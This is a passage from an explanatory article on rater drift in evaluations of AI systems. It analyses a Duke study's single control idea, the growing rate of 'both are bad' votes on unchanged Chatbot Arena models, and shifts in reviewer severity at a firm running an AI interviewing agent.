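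### Subtracting the control's change

The AI ideas' average score also rose, by 0.29 points. To remove any drift from this gain, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the control. Suppose someone gave the AI ideas an average of 5.0 and then 5.5, and gave the control a 6 and then a 7. The AI ideas gained half a point, but an unchanged idea gained a full point, so this person's corrected gain is −0.5. The average over all 63 people, from unrounded figures, is:

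(rise in AI ideas) − (rise in control) = 0.29 − 0.44 ≈ −0.156

The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.766 to 0.454.

Economists call this method difference in differences. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains that the change in an untreated group is used to estimate the effect of everything other than the treatment that changed over time. Here the treatment is refitting the selector, which could not have improved the control.

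Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappeared once they accounted for drift. That is too strong, because the interval includes both a loss of about three-quarters of a point and a gain of 0.45 points, which is larger than the uncorrected gain of 0.29. The study did not prove that there was a gain or, despite its title, that there was drift.

A developer would be wrong to ignore the control and keep the whole 0.29 just because the control's rise was not statistically significant. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) explain in *Negative controls* that a control with no clear change can't prove there is no bias, since the sample may be too small or two biases may cancel out. Here the best estimate of the drift is larger than the gain it might explain.

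In an earlier version of the study, Zhang and colleagues also argue that the participants' standards had changed because the refitted selector's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the participants' scores in the first survey, but a weaker one in the second. However, two other factors would weaken the correlation even if nobody's standards had changed. A fitted model usually predicts new data less well than the data used to fit it, and the second survey contained only ideas that the refitted selector had rated highly, which left less variation to predict. A correlation of 0.32 also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores, so a large gain was never very likely.

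### How much depends on one control

Most of the uncertainty in the corrected gain comes from the control. Each person's AI average covers six ideas, while the control is a single idea, so its noise isn't averaged out across ideas. Even if Zhang and colleagues had known exactly how much the AI ideas' scores rose, the control would have left a margin of about 0.56 points either way, compared with the actual margin of 0.61.

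A few people can therefore change the result. The earlier version left out three of the 60 participants because their scores for the control had changed so much, and reported a significant rise of 0.61 points among the other 57. In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues keep everyone and also report the result under various rules for excluding people, two of which use the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the changes.

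| Whom the rule excludes | People left | Rise in control | p-value for control | Rise in AI ideas | Corrected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| Anyone more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half | 62 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Anyone more than 1 interquartile range outside it | 60 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| Anyone at least 2 standard deviations from the average change | 59 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.05 |

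The p-value is the probability of a shift at least this large if there were no drift. The averages imply that the one person excluded by the 1.5-range rule had raised the control's score by about nine points. Without that person, the corrected gain is almost exactly zero. The stricter rule also excludes two people whose scores fell by a combined ten points or so, which makes the drift statistically significant.

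An evaluator who excludes people because their scores changed too much partly determines the result, since the study measures that change. It is safer to exclude people for reasons unrelated to the repeat, such as failing a blank control or finishing the survey in two minutes.

Even these 63 people provide somewhat less evidence than 63 independent raters would. Members of the same research group rated the same control and probably discuss research with one another, so their scores may be correlated. Treating the scores as independent makes the published intervals a little too narrow.

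### When the control and the AI ideas drift differently

Difference in differences relies on the parallel trends assumption that, without the refitting, the AI ideas' scores would have changed by as much as the control's. A similar assumption in medical research is that a bias is equally large for the control and the outcome of interest. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call that assumption restrictive and probably unrealistic.

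The control in the Duke study is open to doubt because it was a real, published idea, and participants could have come across the paper or related work between the surveys. A new discovery in their field might also make that idea look more promising without affecting the AI ideas.

Participants had also seen the control before, whereas many of the AI ideas in the second survey were new to them. An idea may be easier to follow on a second reading and get a higher score for that reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such an effect. How much of the control's rise came from familiarity makes a large difference to the corrected gain:

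| Cause of the control's rise of 0.44 | Drift that also affects new AI ideas | Gain from refitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General generosity only | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| Half generosity, half familiarity | 0.22 | +0.07 |
| Familiarity only | 0 | +0.29 |

If a second reading made the control easier to follow, its clarity rating should have risen. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in clarity or in any of the other seven qualities. This is weak evidence against familiarity, because the clarity scale has only three steps and participants rated clarity inconsistently. Their agreement with themselves was 0.29 on a version of kappa, compared with 0.60 for originality.

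Steady drift should make ratings rise more among people who waited longer between surveys. The study found no sign of this either, but with one control per person, it could have detected only a strong relationship between the length of the wait and the rise in ratings.

The control also tended to score lower after AI ideas that the selector rated highly, perhaps because people compare ideas with one another, although this too could be chance. If the second survey's AI ideas were better, they may have lowered the control's score and hidden some of the drift.

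Subtracting the control's change can also correct by the wrong amount, because the control scored well above the AI ideas. Suppose raters become more generous and raise every score by 7 per cent. A control at 6 then gains 0.42 points, while an AI idea at 4.5 gains only 0.32, so the subtraction removes too much. If raters instead close a tenth of the gap between each score and a perfect 10, the control gains 0.4 points and the AI idea 0.55, so the subtraction removes too little.

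Economists have studied this problem. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that trends parallel in the original units will usually not be parallel in logarithms. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show that the choice of scale makes no difference only if, roughly, the two groups are as similar as random assignment would make them, their scores would not change over time without the treatment, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. A published human idea and a set of AI ideas are not similar in that way, and a study of drift can't assume that scores stay the same.

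### AI ideas that appeared in both surveys

The selector chose from the same pool both times, so it sometimes chose the same idea again. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second survey had also been in the first. Counting the control, repeats made up more than half of the second survey, compared with no more than a tenth of the items in the machine translation contests and the study by Qiu and colleagues. Nobody had told the Duke participants to expect repeats, but they could easily have noticed them, and some may have tried to match their earlier scores.

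The repeated ideas also weaken the test of the selector, because an idea that appears in both surveys can't have improved. When Zhang and colleagues excluded these ideas, the uncorrected gain rose from 0.29 to 0.57 points and the corrected gain from −0.156 to +0.12, so there is no longer any reason to think that refitting made the ideas worse. But the gain remains unproven, because 0.12 is small compared with the margin of 0.61 in the main analysis and the check uses fewer ratings.

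Because of the overlap, the same people happened to rate saved AI outputs twice, which the design did not otherwise include. Zhang and colleagues report that ratings rose by 0.13 points among 24 people who rated all seven ideas again. That suggests less drift than the full group's rise on the control, though 24 people are too few to be sure.

### What several controls per person would have added

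Zhang and colleagues used only one control per person to keep the survey short enough to complete, and suggest that more would reduce the noise. With four controls per person, the margin of error on the average drift would shrink from about 0.56 to 0.28 points, provided the noise in each rating is independent. A rise of 0.44 points would then be clear evidence that the repeated ideas' scores had changed. Rating three more ideas would add about ten minutes to each participant's survey.

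Several controls would also show whether a change comes from one unusual idea or from a shift in the participant's scoring, which can look alike with a single control. If a participant's scores for four controls change by +9, 0, −1 and 0, the first change needs its own explanation, such as a misreading or a slip on the form. If they change by +2, +1, +2 and +1, the participant has probably become more generous.

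*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes an evaluation that gave each grader five repeated questions. The analysis used exact matches and kappa to measure only consistency, but the average change in ratings on those repeats would also have measured drift. The five graders also differed greatly in severity. When judging whether answers stayed within scope, one marked 1 of 30 outputs as below target and another marked 13. Giving people in the same field some of the same controls would help distinguish strict graders from poor ideas. The Duke study could make this distinction only within a research group.

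At least two of the controls should be AI ideas chosen at random from the first survey. They resemble the ideas under test and have similar scores, so the correction depends less on whether more generous raters raise low and high scores equally. Keeping some human-written controls would show whether scores for the two kinds drift differently. If human ideas rose by 0.44 points and saved AI ideas by only 0.10, the correction should subtract the AI ideas' change, giving a gain of 0.19 instead of −0.16.

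Saved AI ideas don't solve the problem of familiarity, since participants have seen them before too. A third survey would help separate familiarity from drift. In *The effect of acute exercise on objectively measured sleep and cognition*, older adults took the same tests three times before exercising. The researchers estimated noise by comparing the second and third results, because practice was most likely to affect the change between the first and second. Similarly, if familiarity raised the control's score, most of the rise should come at the second showing, whereas steady drift would continue at the third.

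Zhang and colleagues could have avoided the correction if they only wanted to know whether the refitted selector was better. Before the first survey, they could have randomly set aside half of each pool of 100 ideas. In the second survey, the old and refitted selectors would each have picked three ideas from the unseen half, and each participant would have rated all six on the same day without knowing which selector had picked them. Any drift since the first survey would have affected the ratings of both sets, so the researchers could have compared them directly.

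## Unchanged chatbots judged by the public for fifteen months

The Duke researchers could show people an identical idea twice, but only 63 people rated it. The public website Chatbot Arena has more than a million votes on models that stayed the same, but the questions and answers were new each time. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes the site as an open platform for evaluating models by human preference. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

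Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined whether the users had changed instead, using 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Each vote compared two models, both of them fixed versions. Some were dated releases that a vendor promises not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, and the rest were open-weight models, which anyone can download as a finished file. The researchers excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to a model that changed over time.

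The quality of the system was the only term in the score that stayed fixed. Visitors wrote their own prompts and the models generated new answers, so this is a looser control than a saved output. Lucky and unlucky answers should balance out over so many votes, but the prompts may have become harder as people learned what chatbots can do and asked for more.

### What a "both are bad" vote measures

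A voter who prefers A to B only has to compare the two answers. A voter who rejects both is also comparing them with a standard. Chen and colleagues model that standard as a threshold r, the lowest quality the voter will accept. If q_A and q_B are the qualities of the two answers as the voter perceives them, the voter rejects both when:

max(q_A, q_B) < r

The verdict therefore depends on the better of the two answers, and it can change for several reasons. In this example, the voter at first accepts any answer worth at least 6 out of 10.

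| | Answer A seems | Answer B seems | Threshold | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 5 | 7 | 6 | B is better |
| The voter's standard rises | 5 | 7 | 7.5 | Both are bad |
| The voter reads more closely and finds mistakes | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | Both are bad |
| A harder prompt leads to worse answers | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | Both are bad |

Chen and colleagues say a voter has become pickier if they apply a higher standard or read more closely. A harder prompt produces the same vote without any change in the voter.

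The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site hardly changed, from 19.4 per cent in May 2023 to 20.6 per cent in August 2024. But the models improved a great deal over that time. Their ratings imply that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. If voters' standards and prompts had stayed the same, "both are bad" votes should have become rarer.

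To remove the effect of the changing line-up, Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models only with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Suppose voters reject both answers from a weak pair 20 per cent of the time in 2023 and 28 per cent in 2024. If the site has moved most of its traffic to a stronger pair with a rejection rate of 20 per cent, the overall rejection rate will barely change. Giving each pair its own level accounts for the difference between weak and strong pairs, so β reflects only the change within pairs.

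### Harsher verdicts, but the same winners

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1 per cent. Its 95 per cent interval is about 1.4 to 2.1, which is wide for a million votes. Votes from the same week tend to be correlated, for example after a news story or a fault on the site, and allowing for this more than doubled the margin of error.

Fourteen chatbot pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, calculated without fitting a regression.

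Few pairs lasted the full fifteen months. Voters cast 92 per cent of the votes in 2024, and half of all votes concerned pairs that the site had used for about two months or less. The fifteen-month trend therefore combines many short, overlapping comparisons. Among pairs that lasted at least six months, mostly open-weight models from 2023, the rise was 1.10 points a month, so the long-run drift may have been slower than the main estimate.

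The extra rejections did not change which model people preferred. These are the trends for January to August 2024, when the site was busiest:

| Outcome | Average | Change per month, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are bad | 17.2% | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.5% | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.3% | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the wins | 66.5% | 0.00 |

The last row covers pairs of models with clearly different ratings. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share should have moved towards 50 per cent. Over those months, a rise or fall of up to 1.9 points in that share could have gone undetected, whereas "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

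One would expect this if voters became harsher on every answer equally. A voter who takes a point off everything will see a 5 and a 7 as a 4 and a 6, and still prefer the same answer. Drift that affects some answers more than others, such as a growing dislike of long ones, could change which answer the voter prefers.

Rejections can also hide a change in preferences, because a voter who rejects both answers doesn't record which was better. Suppose the stronger model wins 40 of 60 decisive votes, or 67 per cent, and 12 of those votes later turn into rejections. Its share would stay at 67 per cent if eight of the 12 had favoured it, but would rise to 71 per cent if only six had, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable.

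The ranking was also less steady before 2024. In the first months, when there were few votes and models, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then settled 4 to 6 points below it. A steady average doesn't guarantee that the top model's position is secure. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile new study warns* reports that on most platforms, removing less than 0.3 per cent of the ratings is enough to change which model ranks first.

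Individual preferences are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who compared the same two responses in two sessions preferred the same one both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. Because of this noise, an evaluator needs many comparisons, even though comparisons protect a trend from shared drift.

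### Harder prompts, changed servers and a new website

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes, each of which removes or reduces one rival explanation.

| Votes in the analysis | Rise per month, in points | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 | ±0.35 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 | ±0.33 |
| Prompts that recur often | 1.61 | ±1.88 |
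| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 | ±0.39 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 | ±0.57 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | ±0.31 |
| Trend between changes to the voting page | 1.03 | ±0.61 |

Harder prompts are the most difficult explanation to rule out, as the question does affect the verdict. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that draws on Arena were 37 per cent more likely for questions GPT-4.1 had rated very easy, whereas the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference.

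The public log records each prompt's language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven tags for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, but not the prompt itself. A single language model assigned all the tags using the same written criteria, which matters because automatic labels can drift too. In LMArena's later analysis, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the share of prompts labelled "instruction following" fell largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter labelling model.

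Adjusting for the recorded features lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. But those features explain just 2 per cent of the variation in votes on a given pair, and a tag can't show that one coding question is much harder than another. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much unrecorded features could matter if they were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. If all prompt features together explained 10 per cent of the variation, the trend would shrink to 0.98 points a month. It would vanish only if they explained 23 per cent, which would be a lot because single votes depend heavily on the individual voter and answer. Harder prompts could therefore plausibly account for part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

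A fixed model can also give worse answers if something goes wrong on the computers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September that year. Users had complained, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

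That episode came after the Arena data, but similar faults could have affected earlier models. To check, Chen and colleagues looked for changes in the length of each model's answers. Only eight of the 40 models they examined passed their strict test of stability, and the rise appeared among those too. Length is a limited check, since some of Anthropic's bugs put odd characters or broken code into answers, which need not change their length much. Verdicts also became harsher on models from many companies, which is stronger evidence against faults as the explanation, because those models are unlikely to have developed faults at the same steady pace.

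The voting page's public source code also shows 56 changes during the period, 11 of them major. If a redesign had encouraged people to reject both answers, the share of votes rejecting both should have jumped when the page changed. At the major changes, the share shifted by an average of 1.6 percentage points in either direction, the same as at 36 arbitrary dates, and the only two statistically significant shifts were downward. The share also kept rising between changes. These dates are when the code changed, however, and the new page may have gone live somewhat later.

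### The same voters and the newcomers

To test whether stricter voters had replaced lenient ones, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters whose votes in the log spanned at least a month. Within the same voter, "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. In a smaller set of 11,642 votes, from voters who had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 ± 1.3 points.

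Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share rejecting both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month of later arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was about 12 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair than a newcomer in May 2023. If these really were first votes, practice on the site can't explain the rise. People may have brought higher standards from using better chatbots elsewhere.

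The log identifies voters by network address, which makes the contrast between old and new voters less reliable than it appears. A "voter" who becomes harsher could be a changing group of people who share an office or university address. Someone who votes from home and then from a café may count as two voters, and the second would look like a newcomer. Still, it would be surprising if shared addresses alone produced both trends.

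Following the same voter doesn't rule out harder prompts either, because voters write their own prompts. A person who asked for a limerick in 2023 might ask for a working program in 2024. For voters who judged the same pair twice, adjusting for the recorded features of the prompt left the rise almost unchanged, at 2.24 points. That adjustment can't account for difficulty that the tags miss.

The voters might also have been reacting to the last good model they saw, much as listeners rated old voices lower beside modern ones. Arena allows an unusually good test of this because the site chooses which models a visitor sees. Seeing a model rated 100 points higher in the previous comparison changed the chance of rejecting the next pair by −0.11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.18. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter's choices only with that voter's other choices, people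 were slightly more lenient after seeing a strong model. Any effect of better models must therefore build up more slowly.

Rejections of fixed pairs showed no clear pattern when new top models arrived. They jumped by 5.0 points when gpt-4o-2024-05-13 appeared but fell by 1.3 points when gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 did. The largest jump, 8.7 points, came in the last week of the log. Daily traffic also rose by nearly a third that week, so many of the voters may have been new. Without that week, the main trend is 1.56 points a month.

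### Removing the drift with other models' votes

Chen and colleagues next asked whether an evaluator could correct for the drift without knowing its cause. They took 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they used only the pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher verdicts had become in each month, then subtracted that change from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.

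Suppose voters reject both answers in 15 per cent of a model's comparisons in March and 21 per cent in June. If rejections rose by 5 points on other fixed pairs over the same months, June's adjusted figure is 16 per cent, and only 1 point of the rise is specific to this model and its opponents. The correction excludes the model's own pairs because, if the model had deteriorated, including them would inflate the correction and hide part of the decline.

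Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise in rejections of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Subtracting the same number of points from every pair worked well partly because the drift was similar for weak, middling and strong pairs, at 1.63, 1.76 and 1.75 points a month.

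The correction removes any change the models share, which would include the effects of harder prompts or a confusing new button. Its success shows that the drift was shared, but not that the voters caused it. Removing all shared changes makes the method more useful to a developer who wants to know whether one model has deteriorated, since none of those causes should count against the model. But the correction also hides a real decline if it affects all the reference models at once, for instance because the site has shortened the answers it allows. Using reference models from several companies helps only if the fault lies with one company.

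Arena's leaderboard instead uses a fixed model to set its scale. LMArena's analysis gives Mixtral 8x7B, an old open-weight model, a score of 1,114 every time and calculates all other scores relative to it. This keeps the scale in place, but the scores don't measure whether voters find any answers acceptable. The rating method counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie, and a tie narrows the gap between two models, as Tang and colleagues explain. If voters rejected twice as many answers from every model but kept the same preferences, the scores would move closer together, as if the models had become more alike, though their order would stay roughly the same. If voters lost their taste for Mixtral's style in particular, every other model's score would rise.

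Later figures from Arena are harder to interpret because they don't follow fixed pairs. Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, reports that in comparisons between the top 25 models, "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20 per cent to about 12 per cent after the release of OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, and that the latest figure was about 9 per cent. The top 25 were different models each time, and Gostev notes that prompts and expectations had shifted too. Voters' standards may have stopped rising, or the models may have improved faster than standards rose. Votes on a few unchanged models throughout would help to distinguish these explanations.

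### A higher standard or closer reading

Chen and colleagues favour adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge something against a reference point formed by everything similar they have experienced. As chatbots improve, the reference point rises and an unchanged chatbot seems worse. The evidence fits this explanation, but the average rating of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over the fifteen months, so anything else that grew during that time would fit nearly as well.

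Voters might also have widened their idea of a bad answer as truly bad ones became rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues' *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018) found that this effect persisted even when the researchers paid people to resist it. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people usually become more reluctant to report something when it is rare, and that the direction of the effect can depend on whether they learn after each decision if they were right.

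Voters may instead have started reading more closely, without changing their standards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who scored the same answer 47 one time and 1 another. The chatbot had only repeated the prompt, so the 1 was right and the 47 probably came from careless reading. If Arena's voters had learned to check answers for invented facts or broken code, their later verdicts would be harsher and more accurate.

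Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish closer reading from a higher standard. An evaluator could save some answers with a planted factual error and others that are correct but dull. Closer reading should lower scores mainly for the answers with errors, while a higher standard should lower scores for both kinds. Having graders list the faults they find would also help. If they find the same faults in March and June but give lower scores in June, they have become stricter about those faults.

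### When drift should stay in the score

Calling all drift an error assumes that the right score for an unchanged answer never changes. This assumption is reasonable when graders check arithmetic against a written guide. It is less clearly reasonable when users judge whether a chatbot's answer was good enough for them, since they may need more from a chatbot than they did a year earlier.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients rate their own health. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that these ratings can't be checked against an outside standard, because each patient is their own standard. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of a person who rated chronic pain at 7 out of 10, suffered a kidney stone, and then rated the same chronic pain at 5, although it had not eased. A doctor who relied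 on the new score would wrongly credit the treatment with reducing the pain.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three changes that can alter what a rating means. All three have counterparts in chatbot grading, and each needs to be handled differently.

| What changes | Example with a chatbot | How to treat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
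| The standard | The same small mistake now costs two points instead of one | Remove it when tracking the model, keep it when tracking satisfaction |
| The priorities | Accuracy now matters more than a friendly tone | Keep it if users really need more accuracy, and score the two qualities separately |
| The meaning of the quality | "Helpful" used to mean explaining a task and now means completing it | Start a new scale, with some saved answers scored on both |

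Developers should remove the drift when checking whether an update has damaged a model, but leave it in when judging whether customers will keep paying, because customers who find the old answers inadequate may leave even though the model has not got worse. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. If satisfaction with a model fell from 80 to 74 per cent and satisfaction with fixed reference models also fell by 6 points, the adjusted figure would still be 80 per cent. The model would not have deteriorated, but 26 per cent of its users would now be dissatisfied.

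Scores can fall even if users' needs haven't risen, because graders may be bored or may mark an answer down when they recognise an outdated style. How people use the answers would be better evidence. For example, an evaluator could ask programmers whether they would use saved code in their current work without changing it. If as many say yes as a year ago but give the code lower scores, their standards have risen faster than their needs. If fewer would use it because their projects have become more demanding, the lower score reflects a loss of usefulness.

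The choice also affects training. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answers are acceptable, and a voter in 2024 might have rejected an answer that a similar voter accepted in 2023. Pooling the two years' labels would teach the model a mixture of standards. A developer who wants to meet current expectations can give recent labels more weight or have people judge the old answers again. To hold models to a fixed minimum, the developer should instead adjust the later labels to the original standard.

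## A deployed interviewing agent whose reviewers changed

On Chatbot Arena, a fixed model's rising rejection rate couldn't mean that the model had got worse. A company that keeps updating its AI product can't rule that out. Zhang and Esposito studied such a case at micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI agent conducts live job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, the firm updated the agent three times, and the group of people scoring its interviews also changed. The byline of Esposito and Zhang's *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists Esposito as micro1's chief economist, so the study is not independent of the firm.

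Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They worked through a checklist covering nine areas, such as latency (how long the agent takes to reply), conversation structure and frozen video. Zhang and Esposito average the share of checklist items passed across the nine areas to get a stability index, which they express in standard deviations. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as lost data, and rated their overall impression from 1 to 10.

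Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch and worked alone until reviewer B joined for the batch of 21 May. From then on, B scored about half of each batch. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all from the 21 May batch. Apparently only one reviewer scored each recording. In the largest batch, for example, A scored 147 recordings and B scored 188, which adds up to the batch's total of 335.

### How overlapping reviewers reveal severity

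A and B never scored the same recording, but they scored recordings from the same batches, so within each batch they were judging the agent as it was during the same few days. If the firm assigned recordings without regard to interview difficulty, any gap between their averages beyond chance comes from the reviewers. On average, B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than A on the same batches.

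The reviewer who scored a recording predicts its score far better than the fortnight it came from. The date of the batch alone explains 1.4 per cent of the variation in the index, and adding the reviewer raises this to 16.2 per cent.

Reviewer A also makes the months comparable. If A's standards stayed the same, a change in A's average between batches reflects a change in the agent, and B's scores can be put on A's scale by adding 0.79. Had A left just before B started, nobody could have told a stricter reviewer from a worse agent. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for software that analyses ratings, warns that results are ambiguous when groups of judges are not linked in this way. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that even several ratings of each output are not enough if one group of raters scores only items that nobody else sees.

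### Why the raw trend looked flat

The batch of 9 May came before B joined. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, which lowered the average by:

112/260 × 0.79 ≈ 0.34

Over the same three months, the index rose by 0.48 after adjustment for the reviewers. The raw average therefore rose by only:

0.48 − 0.34 ≈ 0.13, allowing for rounding

Across the whole period, the raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, so a manager who read the raw averages would have concluded that five months of engineering had achieved nothing. Adjusted for reviewer severity, the scores rose by 0.102 a month, with a standard error of 0.021. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no such adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month.

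### Where the two reviewers disagreed

B was stricter than A about only some things. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. The two also disagreed about the pace of the agent's speech and the audio quality, but largely agreed about frozen video, interruptions and whether sound and picture were in sync. Within the same batches, B flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points.

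Zhang and Esposito say reviewers differ when an item asks for a judgement of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and agree when it asks whether something happened, such as whether the video froze. This explanation fits most of the areas, though how well an agent handles an interruption also sounds like a matter of degree. Reviewers also have little room to disagree about freezes, because 99 per cent of recordings got full marks for them, compared with 55 per cent for latency.

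The firm therefore needs a separate correction for each area, because a single correction would be wrong for most of them. If the firm added 0.79 to all of B's standardised scores, B's latency scores would still be 0.61 too low, and the scores for conversation structure would be 0.66 too high. Engineers might then spend weeks on pauses that bother only one reviewer.

The correction also assumes that the gap between the reviewers stays the same. Zhang and Esposito tested this in the nine batches that both reviewers scored. B was stricter in every one, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. If the true gap had been constant, chance would produce that much variation only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The gap did not steadily grow or shrink, so an average correction is reasonable for a trend over several months.

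The correction is less reliable for a single batch. On 10 August the gap was 0.68, and using that figure instead of 0.79 reduces the rise since May from 0.48 to about 0.42. When each reviewer scores half a batch, using the largest gap instead of the smallest would change the corrected average by almost 0.2, as much as the index rose around the agent's April update.

The clearest improvement was in conversation structure. After adjustment, the share of interviews that lost marks for it fell from 63 to 23 per cent. The reviewers nearly agreed in this area, so B's arrival can't explain much of the drop.

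### A drift that both reviewers share

Every check so far compares B with A, or A with A's earlier scores. Suppose that both reviewers became more lenient by about 0.16 standard deviations a month between 9 May and 10 August. An agent that had not changed would appear to gain 0.48 standard deviations. The gap between the reviewers would stay the same, and A's scores alone would show the same false improvement. Arena's voters similarly changed together, though they became harsher.

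Zhang and Esposito assume that their reviewers' scoring did not drift, since the checklist stayed the same and the reviewers did not leave. Both make drift less likely, but people can apply the same checklist differently after hundreds of interviews.

The timing of the improvement gives some reason for doubt. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the latest update. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the April update was slow to take full effect, that someone changed the agent without recording it, or that the mix of interviews changed. The scoring may also have changed. B had just started, and two reviewers who compare notes may settle on a more lenient reading of the checklist. There is no evidence that they did, but it can't be ruled out from the scores.

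Other results are evidence against the reviewers having become more lenient in general. The index improved mainly in areas that engineers had worked on, although several other areas had almost no room to improve. The reviewers' overall impressions showed no clear trend, whereas more lenient reviewers would probably have given higher overall marks too. But the lack of a trend also makes it uncertain how much better the agent seemed to the people watching it.

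### Adding March recordings to later batches

The firm could have measured shared drift by mixing unmarked recordings saved from March into every later batch. If the March recordings first averaged 0.05 and reviewer A gives the same recordings an average of 0.20 in August, A's standards have moved by 0.15. If A's average for new recordings has risen by 0.53 since March, only 0.38 of that rise can come from changes in the agent or the interviews.

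Reviewer B should score the same March recordings. This would measure B's severity without assuming that the firm divides easy and difficult interviews evenly between reviewers. Anyone who joined later could start with these recordings too. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends this arrangement, in which all graders score one common set, for exams where most candidates' work gets only one rating.

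The number of repeats needed depends on how noisy the reviewers are, which can't be estimated from the study because nobody scored a recording twice. Scores for individual interviews vary by about 0.89 standard deviations. If half of that variance is grader noise, the average change on 40 repeats has a 95 per cent margin of about ±0.28. Pooling four batches would narrow the margin to ±0.14. Reviewers cost the firm roughly $13 a recording, so 40 repeats would add a little over $500 to the cost of a batch.

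The firm should pick the recordings at random, since trend scoring in exams has shown that picking by score can create false drift. The recordings must also be hard to recognise as checks. The April update changed the software that produces the agent's voice, so March recordings may sound different from later ones. Adding some from April, May and June would make it harder for reviewers to guess that an unfamiliar voice marks a check. The firm would also need candidates' permission to keep and reuse their interviews.

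Repeats would not rule out every other explanation. Software jobs made up 17 per cent of interviews in March and 27 per cent in May, and from June fewer applicants came through referrals. If the new candidates had better internet connections or gave simpler answers, the agent's scores could rise even if the agent had not improved. A fault in the recording system may also have damaged some files when candidates reconnected. Reviewers would see the same damage each time they scored a file, so rescoring it can't show whether the agent or the recorder failed.

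### What the support tickets add

Candidates who have trouble with an interview can file a support ticket. A change in the reviewers' standards can't affect the number of tickets, so ticket counts are a useful outside check. Zhang and Esposito had daily counts from 5 May to 17 September, averaging 46 interview-related tickets a day. The daily count did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled between May and September, so they compared interview tickets with tickets about other technical problems and with an estimate of how many interviews took place.

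| Period | Monthly change relative to technical tickets | Monthly change per interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 May to mid-September | −9.9% (t = −2.69) | −7.2% (t = −2.20) |
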